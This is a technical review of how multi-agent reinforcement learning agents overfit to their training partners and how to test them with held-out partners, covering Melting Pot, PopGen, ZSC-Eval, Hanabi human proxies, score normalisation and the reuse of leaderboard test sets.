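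*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) proposed a measure called expected action variation, which estimates how much the policies in a population differ from one another. A population made up of copies of one agent has no variation, whatever its size. The paper used the measure to show how a population's behaviour changes when developers add agents or give them different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). It separately tested whether agents benefit from training in more varied environments, and measured that variety by counting the different levels they trained on. The paper describes this count as only a rough proxy and calls for better measures of diversity.

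Counting differences in action can overstate how much strategies differ. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) point out in *POPGEN* that two chefs may take different routes through a kitchen while following the same strategy, such as only carrying onions. A population could therefore vary widely in its actions and still lack a partner who serves the soup.

#### An imaginary partner who lets you down

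Qu and colleagues found a way to vary the partner without building a population. Each agent trains with an adversary that stands in for its partner. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward, but pays a penalty for behaving differently from the real partner. If agent i follows policy x and its partner follows y, the agent tries to maximize:

min over p of [ U(x, p) + (1/τ) · KL(p, y) ]

Here p is the adversary's policy, U is the agent's expected reward, and KL is a standard measure of how far p departs from y. The number τ sets how cautious the agent is. When τ is close to zero, any departure carries a large penalty, so the adversary behaves just like the real partner. When τ is large, it can behave much worse.

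In their free-riding example, an agent that works is sure of 0.6 points, and one that rests gets 1 point if its partner works. If the partner works nine times in ten, resting earns 0.9 on average, so an ordinary agent rests. With τ = 1, the adversary works about 77% of the time and the value of resting, including the penalty term, falls to 0.84, so the agent still rests. With τ = 10, the adversary almost never works and the value of resting falls to 0.23, so the agent works.

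They also prove that in any symmetric two-player game of this kind, the amounts the two players spend on effort differ by at most δ in every equilibrium once τ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and on how randomly the players act. Halving this limit on free-riding can therefore take four times as much caution.

To test the method, they trained 30 pairs of agents with it and 30 pairs with independent PPO, a common algorithm in which each agent learns separately and treats the others as part of its environment. They then paired all the agents in a 60-by-60 table. In the cooking game, agents earned 10 points for putting an onion in the pot and lost 0.2 points for every move. The PPO agents produced a checkerboard of high and low scores, because two free-riders from different runs got little done together. The cautious agents trained with the method both worked. They scored higher with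 their own partners than the PPO agents did with theirs, and did about as well with new partners.

The improvement had limits in some games. In a chasing game, the cautious agents scored slightly lower in training but did much better with new partners and against a new runner. In a reduced version of Hanabi, they still lost some of their score with strangers, but less than the ordinary agents did.

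Qu and colleagues also tried the method on language models that solve school mathematics problems in pairs. Each model first answers alone, then sees both answers and revises its own, twice. A problem counts as solved only if both models end up with the right answer. They trained four Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and paired models of different sizes. The cautious models did better in all six pairings, with relative gains between 3% and 19%. The largest gain raised the share of problems solved from 71.1% to 84.8%. The cautious models also did 2% to 14% better when paired with a Llama model that had no training for the task.

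The gains seem to come from handling the partner's answers better, since the two kinds of model were about equally good at their first answers. But the paper calls this experiment preliminary, and its tables give no margin of error. The scoring also makes the results hard to interpret. The smallest Qwen2.5 model paired with the largest Qwen3 model had the highest joint score, and replacing the small model with a 3-billion-parameter one lowered it. The small model may have learned to copy its partner's answer, which would raise the joint score but would work poorly with a partner that is often wrong.

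#### Partners written by a language model

Teiletche and colleagues use a language model to create the partners. It first writes many descriptions of ways to play, such as a cook who only fills pots, and picks the realistic, relevant and specific ones. It then turns each of these into a short program that can play the game. The same model uses recordings of the program's play to judge whether it behaves as described, and a second model suggests corrections. A new agent then trains with the finished partners, spending more time with those it does badly with.

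For the test, the researchers wrote four partners per game by hand and never showed them to the language models. They compared their agents with agents trained on four other kinds of population. In the cooking game Overcooked, the average team rewards over five training runs were:

| How the training partners were made | With training partners | With held-out partners | With the worst held-out partner |
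|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model (PopGen) | 212 | 121 | 31 |
| Trained to have incompatible conventions (CoMeDi) | 313 | 86 | 11 |
| Separate self-play runs | 134 | 63 | 0 |
| Self-play runs plus their earlier versions (fictitious co-play) | 157 | 41 | 0 |
| Rewarded for acting differently from one another (MEP) | 126 | 34 | 2 |

The agents that scored highest in training lost nearly three quarters of their reward with held-out partners and came second. Part of each drop may come from the held-out partners' limited skills rather than overfitting, since some of them do only one or two jobs. The scores with held-out partners are easier to compare, because all the agents had the same four partners.

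PopGen had the highest average with held-out partners in all four games and was best with 14 of the 16 partners. The evidence from Overcooked is weaker than these results suggest, because its five runs there had a standard deviation of 59 points and most of the average came from one partner, with whom the PopGen agents earned 341 points. They earned 53 points with each of the two partners who only serve soup, while the CoMeDi agents earned 141 and 112.

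A separate experiment varied the number of different partners while keeping the amount of training the same. With one or two partners, every agent scored close to zero with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the worst score improved sharply, and adding the fourth raised the average by 34%. Further partners added little, probably because Overcooked has only a few jobs to do. A game with more possible strategies might require many more partners.

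### Whether ordinary training overfits at all

*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* questions whether any of this is necessary. It argues that the constant change in partners during independent training, which most research treats as a problem to fix, already gives agents a variety of partners.

Its experiment used the game in which observers help drones find targets. The researchers compared three kinds of training. In the first, each agent learned separately with independent PPO. In the second, agents played with a rotating pool of teammates that used three different learning algorithms. In the third, all drones shared one policy and all observers shared another. The test replaced one teammate per game with an agent trained by a fourth algorithm:

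| Training | With own team | With one unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 125 | 129 |
| Rotating teammates | 153 | 175 |
| Shared policies | −4 | 6 |

The independent agents lost no performance when re-paired, according to the formula that Lanctot and colleagues use. Rotating the teammates took three times as much training in total, and the paper reports that its advantage was not statistically significant. If this held generally, developers could avoid building a population.

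The evidence for doing without the rotation is weaker than it looks. The paper infers that the two methods perform similarly because their standard deviations are large and overlap, but a standard deviation measures how much scores vary from game to game, not how uncertain the average is. With that much variation, a 45-point gap would exceed the usual margin of error after roughly 110 games per method. The paper doesn't report how many games or training runs it used. The test was also mild, because it replaced only one of the team's four members.

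Other experiments contradict the proposed explanation. The laser-tag agents also learned independently, with partners who kept changing, and they lost between a third and nearly three quarters of their reward. Qu and colleagues used independent PPO itself, and training in their cooking game ended in free-riding every time.

The finding that these particular agents coped with a new teammate may still be right. In the drone game, each agent receives its own reward, so it can't profit from leaving the work to others. There may also be few arbitrary choices to agree on, as in the apple game. The PopGen experiments include a similar case, a game about collecting food together, in which agents trained on a self-play population scored 0.78 with their training partners and 0.81 with held-out ones. Independent training evidently leads to severe dependence in some games and none in others, so a developer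 has to measure it in the specific game they are using.

### Blind spots that all the runs share

Cross-play only reveals differences between runs, so it won't expose a skill that every run of a method neglects. Teiletche and colleagues found such a skill in Overcooked. They examined 20 self-play agents from separate seeds, and all of them spent most of their effort fetching onions and putting them in pots, while deliveries of finished soup rounded to 0% of their actions. Any two of these agents would probably do about as well together as with their own partners. But the agents that then trained with them never learned to load onions, and earned no reward with the two held-out partners that needed another agent to do it.

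Similar results can arise by chance. In another of their games, two players have to meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Groups of four self-play runs covered 2.8 of the landmarks on average, and in one group all four runs preferred the same landmark. Teiletche and colleagues present this as a tendency of self-play to collapse into a few conventions. However, four runs that each picked a landmark at random would cover 2.7 on average, so the result could be due to chance. Either way, a developer who had trained only the group that agreed would have measured almost no dependence.

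A developer can also remove the loss in cross-play without making agents better with strangers. In the landmark game, a small bonus for going west would teach the agents in every training run to go west. Their cross-play scores would be perfect, but they would still fail to meet a stranger who goes east. The more often a developer adjusts training to improve cross-play, the more a good score may reflect habits the developer has built into every run.

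An agent trained with generated partners can also overfit to whatever produces them. Google's Gemini models wrote PopGen's partners, judged whether they were realistic and checked whether they behaved as described. A way of playing that these models don't generate, or that they reject as unrealistic, never enters the population. On average, only 66% of the recordings showed the partner's intended behaviour. Adding more partners from the same source wouldn't necessarily supply the missing behaviours.

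Teiletche and colleagues partly checked for this by writing the held-out partners by hand, but those partners are still simple programs, and they say a study with people is still needed. Developers could also train agents on partners from one generator and test them on partners from another. This would reveal habits specific to the first generator, though two language models trained on similar text may well leave out the same ways of playing.

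## Building a held-out population and scoring agents against it

Swapping partners between training runs can't expose a weakness that all the runs share. To expose one, a tester has to build partners that learned to play in some other way, and Melting Pot includes a procedure for this. Leibo and colleagues call the game itself (its map, objects and rules) the substrate, the agents under test the focal population, and the tester's own co-players, or bots, the background population. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population and a fixed number of places for focal agents. Developers can train in the substrate for as long as they like, but never in the scenario.

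### Making the bots

The tester first chooses a substrate in which each player's reward depends on what the others do. In Clean Up, for example, seven players earn 1 point for each apple they eat, and apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player would rather eat while the others clean.

The tester then decides how the bots should behave and finds rewards that will teach them that behavior. The game's software records events, such as a player eating an apple or zapping another player with a beam, and the tester can attach a reward to any of them. In a game of capture the flag, the bots earned 1 point for zapping an opponent, 2 if that opponent was carrying the flag, and 25 for capturing the flag. These rewards make learning much easier for the bots than for the focal agents, which receive only the pixels around them and the game's own reward.

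When a behaviour is too complicated to train with a single reward, Leibo and colleagues train one network to pursue several simple goals, then write a short script that switches between them when certain events happen. They used this method to make a Clean Up bot that cleans only when others are cleaning.

A tester can even build partners to test for a skill that no existing agent has. In one apple-harvesting game, pairs of players need to guard a room with two entrances and avoid stripping its trees. The researchers knew from earlier work that agents rarely learned to trust each other enough to do this, so they penalised the bots in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to guard one entrance and pick apples only on its own side, which makes it a good partner for any agent that has learned to trust its partner.

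The bots also have to cope with players they didn't train with. Otherwise a focal agent could get a low score because its partner had overfitted. Leibo and colleagues try to prevent this by training the bots alongside other agents likely to resemble the focal agents. In Running With Scissors, bots that specialized in rock, paper or scissors trained with "free" bots that received only the game's ordinary reward.

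Finally, the tester watches each bot play 10 to 30 episodes with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bots, and rejects it if it doesn't behave as intended. This catches bots that have learned the wrong thing altogether, but it can miss occasional lapses. A bot that misbehaves in one episode out of ten has a 35% chance of getting through ten episodes without a lapse, and a 4% chance of getting through 30.

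### How many of the players are strangers

The same bots can make very different tests depending on how many places they fill. Focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode, and some scenarios split the places equally.

Visitor mode is better at exposing arbitrary conventions. In a game called Pure Coordination, eight players collect resources of three colours, and two players who meet earn a reward only to the extent that they have collected the same colour. These were the average rewards in 2021 of agents trained with A3C, a standard learning algorithm:

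| Who is playing | A3C agents | Agent trained in that scenario | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight focal agents, as in training | 4.4 | not applicable | 0.1 |
| Seven focal agents and one bot | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| One focal agent and seven bots that collect colour A | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| One focal agent and seven bots that collect colour B | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| One focal agent and seven bots that collect colour C | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

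With only one stranger present, the focal agents mostly met each other, so their own convention still worked. A tester who used only resident mode would have found almost no dependence.

Resident mode is more useful for testing whether a group's cooperation survives a few outsiders. In one Clean Up scenario, three of the seven players are bots that eat apples and never clean. The four focal agents have to clean the river themselves and keep doing so even though the bots take advantage of them. A group that relies on one member to clean may also fail, because that member might not be among the four chosen.

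To expose fixed roles and free-riding, Leibo and colleagues use a third mode, universalisation, in which every player is a copy of the same focal agent. Universalisation showed that agents trained on Metabolic Cycles with OPRE, the two-level method of Vezhnevets and colleagues, had specialised. They averaged 237.9 points in training and between 138.6 and 177.6 in the four scenarios with bots, but 1.5 with copies of themselves. The bots had evidently filled some of the roles that a group of copies left empty.

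Universalisation involves no unfamiliar agents, so it isn't a held-out test. As with cross-play, a developer can run it during training and correct the problem then.

### Turning rewards into a score

Melting Pot's main measure is the focal per-capita return, which is the average expected reward of the m focal players:

R̄ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

To compare scenarios with different rewards, Leibo and colleagues rescale this average so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1:

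score = (R̄ − R̄ of the worst agent) / (R̄ of the best agent − R̄ of the worst agent)

They mark the ends of this scale with an agent that acts at random and an exploiter, which has trained with the scenario's bots.

Suppose that five of the seven places in Clean Up go to focal agents and two go to bots that help to clean only if at least two other players are cleaning. If the focal agents eat 200, 180, 150, 100 and 42 apples, their average is 672 / 5 = 134.4. The OPRE agents had this same average in the 2021 test. The random agents averaged 42.0 and the exploiters 256.1, so on a scale between those two the OPRE agents would score:

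(134.4 − 42.0) / (256.1 − 42.0) = 0.43

But one group did better than the exploiters, averaging 271.7. These agents were trained with an algorithm called V-MPO and were prosocial, meaning that each received the group's average reward in training. Their result raises the top of the scale, which lowers the OPRE agents' score to 0.40 even though the OPRE agents play the same way as before.

Scores need some rescaling because raw rewards in training and testing aren't comparable. OPRE agents earned nothing in training, but averaged 330.6 apples when three of them joined four bots that cleaned the river for them. That increase doesn't mean the agents had learned to deal with strangers.

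### When the scale misleads

If the bottom of the scale is too low, weak agents can get high scores. In Coins, one of the games that Agapiou and colleagues added in 2022, players who don't cooperate usually end up near zero, while those who do earn large positive rewards. Random agents get a large negative score. Suppose random agents average −200, the trained agents 0 and the best agent in the comparison 10. The trained agents then score 200 / 210 = 0.95. The real agents also scored high, but the researchers watched them play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

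The top of the scale can also be too low. In 16 scenarios of the 2022 release, the first exploiter did no better than random actions. The researchers trained a successful replacement for five of these, all in one version of Running With Scissors. In the other 11, the best agent in the comparison sets the top of the scale, however badly it plays. The 2021 release had a similar problem in King of the Hill, where two teams fight over a piece of ground. In one scenario, the exploiters and the random agents both averaged −990.4, while the V-MPO agents averaged −3.2. The V-MPO agents therefore got a perfect score of 1, although they lost slightly on average.

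An exploiter can fail even though it trains on the test. If the bots are strong from the start, a new exploiter loses every time and learns little about how to improve, whereas agents in self-play begin with opponents as weak as themselves. Exploiters also seek only their own reward, so they can fail in games that require cooperation. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share their rewards might set a better upper limit in those games.

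A random agent's score isn't always a lower limit either. In one of the 2022 cooking scenarios, random agents outscored all the trained ones. The bots were competent cooks, and Agapiou and colleagues explain that the random agents stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. The focal agent also had little to contribute in a similar 2021 scenario, where a random agent working with three bots averaged a reward of 198.6 and a V-MPO agent averaged 125.0. This wasn't overfitting, because the trained agents had never learned to cook.

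These problems would be easier to notice if researchers published the raw rewards of the random agent and the exploiter next to each normalised score. They could also check whether the exploiter clearly beats the random agent before including a scenario in the average.

### What the first tests found

The 2021 tests found their clearest signs of overfitting among prosocial agents. In Stag Hunt, two players who meet earn 4 points each if both have gone for stag. A player who goes for hare earns 2 whatever the other does, and a player who goes for stag alone earns nothing. The OPRE agents averaged:

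| Who is playing | Ordinary OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Exploiter | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal agents only, as in training | 29.5 | 41.6 | not applicable | 1.2 |
| One focal agent and seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 | 65.9 | 2.7 |
| One focal agent and seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 | 54.4 | 1.3 |

The prosocial agents did better as a team than the ordinary agents in training, but little better than random when they visited hare hunters. The ordinary agents averaged 26.4 in the same scenario, so the test wasn't too hard. Leibo and colleagues blame exploitation by defectors for the prosocial agents' poor results in several games, including this one. The rules increased the losses, because the player who earned less from a meeting usually had to sit out the next 200 of the game's 1,000 steps.

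That explanation can't be complete, because the prosocial agents also lost more than half of their reward when they visited stag hunters, who cooperate. They may have depended on their training partners in some other way, such as waiting for them to start each meeting. The result also comes from a single training run per game. In the 2022 tests, which used revised agents, new scenarios and three runs per game, prosocial agents were among the best in Stag Hunt. Agents trained with shared rewards evidently don't always fail with strangers.

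The bots, whose rewards don't count toward the score, earned more on average alongside prosocial agents than alongside ordinary ones. The main exceptions were the cooking and chemistry games, where the prosocial agents had never learned to do their share.

In Running With Scissors, the 2021 tests included an opponent that always goes for rock. An exploiter averaged 0.39 against it, out of a possible reward of 1 per game. The A3C agents averaged −0.01, the same as random actions, and the OPRE agents averaged 0.07. Vezhnevets and colleagues had already found that all their agents could learn to beat players of this kind by training directly against them, though some took much longer. The agents in the 2021 tests could presumably have learned to do so too, but they hadn't learned it through self-play.

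These results are mainly of historical interest. The agents had small networks, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that their results aren't a definitive ranking of the methods. In 2021 V-MPO came first, followed by OPRE and A3C. In 2022 a revised A3C came first and OPRE last. The researchers think the ranking changed mainly because of a component that rescales rewards during training, which V-MPO had used from the start and A3C had not. Such a detail can evidently affect the results more than the choice of learning algorithm does.

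*Hypothetical Minds* (2024), a paper on language-model agents, compares its agents with a new population trained with PPO and reuses the OPRE scores from 2022 for a second comparison. The PPO agents trained for 100 million steps and the OPRE agents for a billion, so their scores don't show which algorithm is better. Leibo and colleagues announced a Melting Pot contest for 2023, which gave other researchers a reason to submit stronger agents.

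### Other ways to find test partners

The easiest test partners to produce are agents from training runs that the developer has set aside. A tester can make as many as needed for any game, but they tend to share the weaknesses of the agents under test. Scripted partners avoid this problem, and the tester knows exactly what they do. However, scripts take more work to write for complicated games, and simple ones like those of Teiletche and colleagues may be much less adaptable than a person. Vezhnevets and colleagues combined the two approaches by training held-out opponents to prefer one resource, so the tester chose the preference and the opponents learned how to act on it.

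#### Models of human players

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, provide test partners for Hanabi that imitate people. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a website where people play Hanabi. They first trained a network to predict each player's next move. The resulting clones played like people in familiar situations but broke down in unfamiliar ones. Pairs of clones scored zero in 11% to 18% of games, and groups of three in 66% to 76%.

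The researchers then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. The training minimised:

(1 − λ) · L + λ · KL(clone, proxy)

Here L is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the agent scores more points, and KL measures how much the new agent's choices differ from the clone's. A higher λ keeps the agent closer to human play. The resulting human proxies scored zero in fewer than 1% of their games, but they became slightly worse at predicting human moves. In games they hadn't seen, the two-player proxies correctly predicted 63% of moves, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones they started from.

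Developers can't download the proxies. They register an experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games over the internet. They may train on 3,079 of the human games, but the rest remain private. The first two-player results were:

| Agent tested with the proxies | Mean score (out of 25) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained to play with a clone of the released human games | 19.41 | 20 |
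| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone of the released human games | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning came close to the average of about 22.8 that each proxy scored with a copy of itself, and it used no human games. Other-play was much less consistent. Its median was 19 but its mean was below 14, which suggests that many games ended with three mistakes and a score of zero. Of these agents, the clone in the last row predicted human moves best but played worst with the proxies.

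Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, in 100 games. It averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when its instructions described the human players' conventions. In three-player games it averaged over 14 points and outscored the other agents in the comparison, which didn't include off-belief learning. Much stronger language models have appeared since.

Running 1,000 games gives a precise average score for one agent, but not for the method that trained it. The self-play and fictitious co-play agents each came from a single training run, and another run might have produced an agent whose conventions suited the proxies better or worse.

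The proxies' resemblance to people is also uncertain. The researchers compared the proxies' moves with human games but hadn't yet had people play with them. All the human games came from one website, whose players follow a shared family of conventions. The researchers argue that this family contains many strategies, which players mix as they like. Even so, a beginner playing in person may play quite differently, so a good score is mainly evidence of how well an agent would play with that online community.

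#### Partners that require different responses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, choose test partners by what they require of the other player. Partners who behave differently, like the two chefs who carry onions by different routes, may still need the same thing from a teammate, so testing an agent with both adds little. The method therefore compares the best responses to the partners instead of the partners themselves:

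1. The tester lists events in the game, such as picking up an onion, and draws a random set of bonuses and penalties for a few of them.
2. One agent trains on the game's reward plus these extras. Another trains alongside it on the game's reward alone and becomes an approximate best response to it.
3. After repeating this many times, the tester counts how often each event happens when each best response plays, which gives it a list of numbers, θ.
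4. The tester puts the products θᵢ · θⱼ into a table and looks for the group of partners whose table has the largest determinant.
5. Less skilled versions of the chosen partners join the test as well.

The determinant is a number calculated from the table, and it is large when the lists differ. For example, if two best responses both have the list (1, 0), all four products are 1 and the determinant is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. If the lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. The second pair requires two different skills, so the tester would choose it.

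The score for each partner is the agent's reward divided by the reward that a best response to that partner earns. If an agent earns 60 points with each of two partners, and the best responses to them earn 200 and 80, it scores 0.30 with the first and 0.75 with the second. Like Melting Pot's scale, this one depends on how well the tester has trained the best response. Wang and colleagues average the middle half of the scores. Because this leaves out the partners with whom the agent does worst, they recommend reporting the spread too.

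They tested this method by ranking five ways of training agents in two Overcooked kitchens and comparing the results with a ranking based on play with people. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model of human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

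The self-play partners were the worst guide to how agents would do with people, as one would expect if those partners resemble the ones the agents trained with. But five methods are too few to be sure of this. Every ranking put ordinary self-play last, so the rankings differed only in how they ordered the other four. Ordering those four at random would give a correlation of at least 0.90 with the human ranking one time in six, and would match it exactly one time in 24.

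The method also depends on the tester's list of events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is hard to complete and may not represent the partners an agent will meet after deployment. For example, the list might not distinguish a cook who hesitates or changes plans halfway through from the other cooks.

### How unfamiliar the test partners should be

If the test partners are too similar to the training partners, an overfitted agent will pass. But partners can be so unfamiliar that no newcomer could do well with them. In the lever game, suppose the tester's bot always pulls the same 1-point lever, chosen at random beforehand from the nine. An exploiter soon learns which lever it is and earns 1 point every time. A newcomer with a single try can expect only 0.11, however it trained. Scored against the exploiter's result, the newcomer would seem badly overfitted, although it had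 no way of knowing which lever to pull.

An exploiter's success shows that an agent can succeed in a scenario if it already knows the bots, but an agent new to them might not work out what to do in time. A fairer upper limit would come from an agent that has played with many similar bots but not these ones.

A tester can also let the agents learn about their new partners before they play together. *The Hanabi Challenge* recommended letting each agent see ten games that its new teammates had played among themselves. An attentive agent can then learn conventions that look arbitrary to an outsider. This method suits deployments in which agents can watch before they join in, but it would overstate how well a self-driving car copes with a driver it meets once at a junction.

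The game also has to require adaptation. Wang and colleagues found that training methods scored nearly the same in two commonly used Overcooked kitchens, where even ordinary self-play did well. The differences grew when they used kitchens where cooks had to pass ingredients in both directions, or added more recipes. The agents also earned a smaller share of what a best response could earn when paired with the more skilled half of the test partners. A test with mostly weak partners might therefore make agents look better than they are.

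How unfamiliar the test partners should be depends on whom the agent will meet in use. A company whose delivery robots will only meet its own robots mostly needs to test them with other versions of its software. If they will share pavements with people and competitors' robots, it needs test partners based on both. If the future partners are unknown, the company can test with several groups, such as agents trained from other seeds, agents trained with other methods, specialists and models of people, and report each score separately. If an agent scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 with these groups, reporting only the average of 0.65 would hide how poorly it works with the models of people.

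## Keeping the test set out of training and design

Test partners stay unfamiliar only as long as nothing about them influences the agents or the people who build them. A developer can break this condition without meaning to cheat, by using test scores to decide what to fix.

### How a test set leaks

The most obvious leak is training an agent in the test scenarios. Exploiters train there on purpose, to show how much reward a player can get. If an ordinary agent did the same, its high score would not show how well it plays with unfamiliar players. This is the only leak that the "anything goes" rule explicitly forbids.

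A developer can also use the test to choose between agents. Suppose someone trains five agents with different learning rates, runs them all on the test and keeps the best. None of the five trained with the test partners, but the developer still chose the winner for how well it did with them. The same happens if a developer uses the test to decide when to stop training. Agapiou and colleagues saved copies of their agents at intervals during training and plotted each copy's score in every test scenario. The curves show whether longer training helps agents do better with unfamiliar partners, but anyone who kept the copy with the highest score would be using the test to choose an agent. The team did not tune its settings on these scores.

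Hiding the scenarios on a server doesn't stop this kind of leak. A developer can submit an agent, receive a score, change the agent and submit it again, learning a little about the hidden scenarios each time.

The code for the Melting Pot scenarios is public, so only researchers' honesty keeps agents from training in them. Even reading about a scenario can be enough to gain an advantage. In one prisoner's dilemma scenario, the bots cooperate until another player has defected against them twice, then defect for the rest of the game. A programmer who knows this can write an agent that defects against each bot exactly once.

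A subtler leak can occur even if developers never see the test scenarios. If the same people build the validation and test scenarios with the same tools, a developer who studies the validation scenarios learns the designers' habits. The test bots may be new, but they will probably retaliate, take turns or free-ride in ways the developer has already seen.

### The best of many attempts

Even a test that reveals nothing but scores becomes less accurate when developers use it to pick a winner. Suppose k agents are equally good, and each agent's measured score differs from its true score by a random error with standard deviation σ. The developer reports the highest score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this score exceeds the true one on average by no more than:

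σ√(2 ln k)

For 20 agents and σ = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 × √(2 × 3.0) = 0.12. The actual average, if the errors are independent, is about 0.09:

| Equally good agents | Average inflation (σ = 0.05) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of agents a developer tries, and trying 1,000 instead of 20 less than doubles it. But an inflation of 0.09 can easily be larger than the difference between two training methods.

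In practice some agents are better than others, so the winner's lead over the average is partly real. If skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in scores, about half of that lead should remain on a fresh test. An agent that scored 0.10 above the average should then score about 0.05 above it.

Playing more games with the same bots averages out luck during play. But an agent may also happen to suit the particular scenarios in the test, and only adding scenarios reduces the error from that.

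The calculation also assumes that the developer fixes all the agents in advance. Someone who uses earlier scores to design later entries can inflate their score further. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 100 sets of random guesses. The best set will get about 54% right by luck. The contestant can then reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50% and answer each question with the majority answer across all 100 sets. This entry will get about 60% right, although the same method would get only 50% on new questions.

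Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in the leaderboards of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. They observe that the possible error of such a leaderboard grows with √k, where k is the number of submissions, when contestants adapt to their scores, but only with √(log k) when entries are fixed in advance. They also ran an attack meant to bias the leaderboard as much as possible, and the leaderboard's accuracy fell rapidly as k rose.

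A developer of game-playing agents could do something similar by accident. If the tester reports a separate score for each game, the developer can combine the policy that happened to do best in one with the policy that happened to do best in another.

### Limiting what a score reveals

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes Thresholdout, a method for reusing a test set while keeping its results reliable. The analyst can access the held-out data only through a program, which compares a model's average result on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program reports only that they agree. If they differ, the model has overfitted, and the program returns the held-out result with random noise added.

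With a held-out set of n independent examples, the program can answer a number of questions exponential in n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits is at most quadratic in n. An analyst who mostly proposes sound models can therefore keep asking questions almost indefinitely, because confirmations reveal little about the held-out set.

Their second method allows any yes-or-no question about the held-out data and limits the risk of error by counting the possible sequences of answers. Suppose a test has a one-in-a-million chance of being badly wrong about an agent designed without any knowledge of the test. After ten pass-or-fail answers, the developer could have seen any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, so the chance that the test is badly wrong about the next agent is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. After 20 answers, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. But if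 no more than two of those 20 answers can be failures, only 211 sequences are possible, and the limit falls to about 0.02%.

An ordinary leaderboard score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places has about 1,000 possible values. By the same counting, a single score can reveal as much as ten pass-or-fail answers.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is designed for competitions. It shows a new score only if the entry beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of 0.05 and a previous best of 0.60, an entry that scores 0.63 still shows as 0.60, while one that scores 0.66 shows as 0.65. Contestants never see small, lucky improvements, so they can't learn from them. For k entries and a test set of n examples, the error of the displayed best score is at most proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3), however the contestants choose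 their entries.

Under the Ladder, contestants don't find out how an unsuccessful entry scored, which makes the entry harder to learn from. They can also get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* calculates that the test data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so organisers would need about ten times as much if someone opened ten accounts.

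These methods are harder to apply to multi-agent tests, which have very few independent examples. A photograph collection may contain thousands of test images, but somebody has to design, train and check the bots for each new scenario. Blum and Hardt give a standard formula for the accuracy of scores when entries are fixed in advance. If scenarios are independent draws and scores lie between 0 and 1, it takes 1,337 scenarios to guarantee with 95% confidence that the scores of 20 agents are all within 0.05 of their true values. With 51 scenarios, the guarantee is only that they are within 0.26. The formula allows for the worst case, so real errors are usually smaller, but it can't guarantee precise scores in a contest with a few dozen scenarios.

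Real contestants also overfit less than the worst case allows. Blum and Hardt examined the entries to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found little overfitting, with the leaderboard's errors mostly within the range expected by chance. Hardt later found that image-recognition rankings largely carry over to other datasets, which suggests that years of reusing a test set needn't ruin comparisons between methods. However, contestants in those cases were fitting models to large collections of images, whereas a programmer who faces a few dozen scenarios can study each one.

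### The 2023 Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public contest in 2023 in which many teams tried to do well on hidden Melting Pot scenarios. The contest attracted more than 600 participants, who competed in four games: Clean Up; a prisoner's dilemma for eight players; a berry-planting game for 16; and Territory, in which nine players claim walls and can remove one another from the game.

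The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | What teams could see | Games per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Code, bots and scores | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice (ten days) | 12 of the 51 hidden | Scores | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 hidden | Nothing until the end | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The baselines were the agents from the 2022 Melting Pot tests. Teams could use the public scenarios however they liked, including for training. For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier entries, and the best one counted.

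The practice phase gave teams access to part of the final test. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, described the practice scenarios in its rules as a new validation set resembling the final one. But according to Trivedi and colleagues, they were a random sample from the final set, three for each game. Teams could therefore adjust their agents to nearly a quarter of the scenarios that would decide the ranking.

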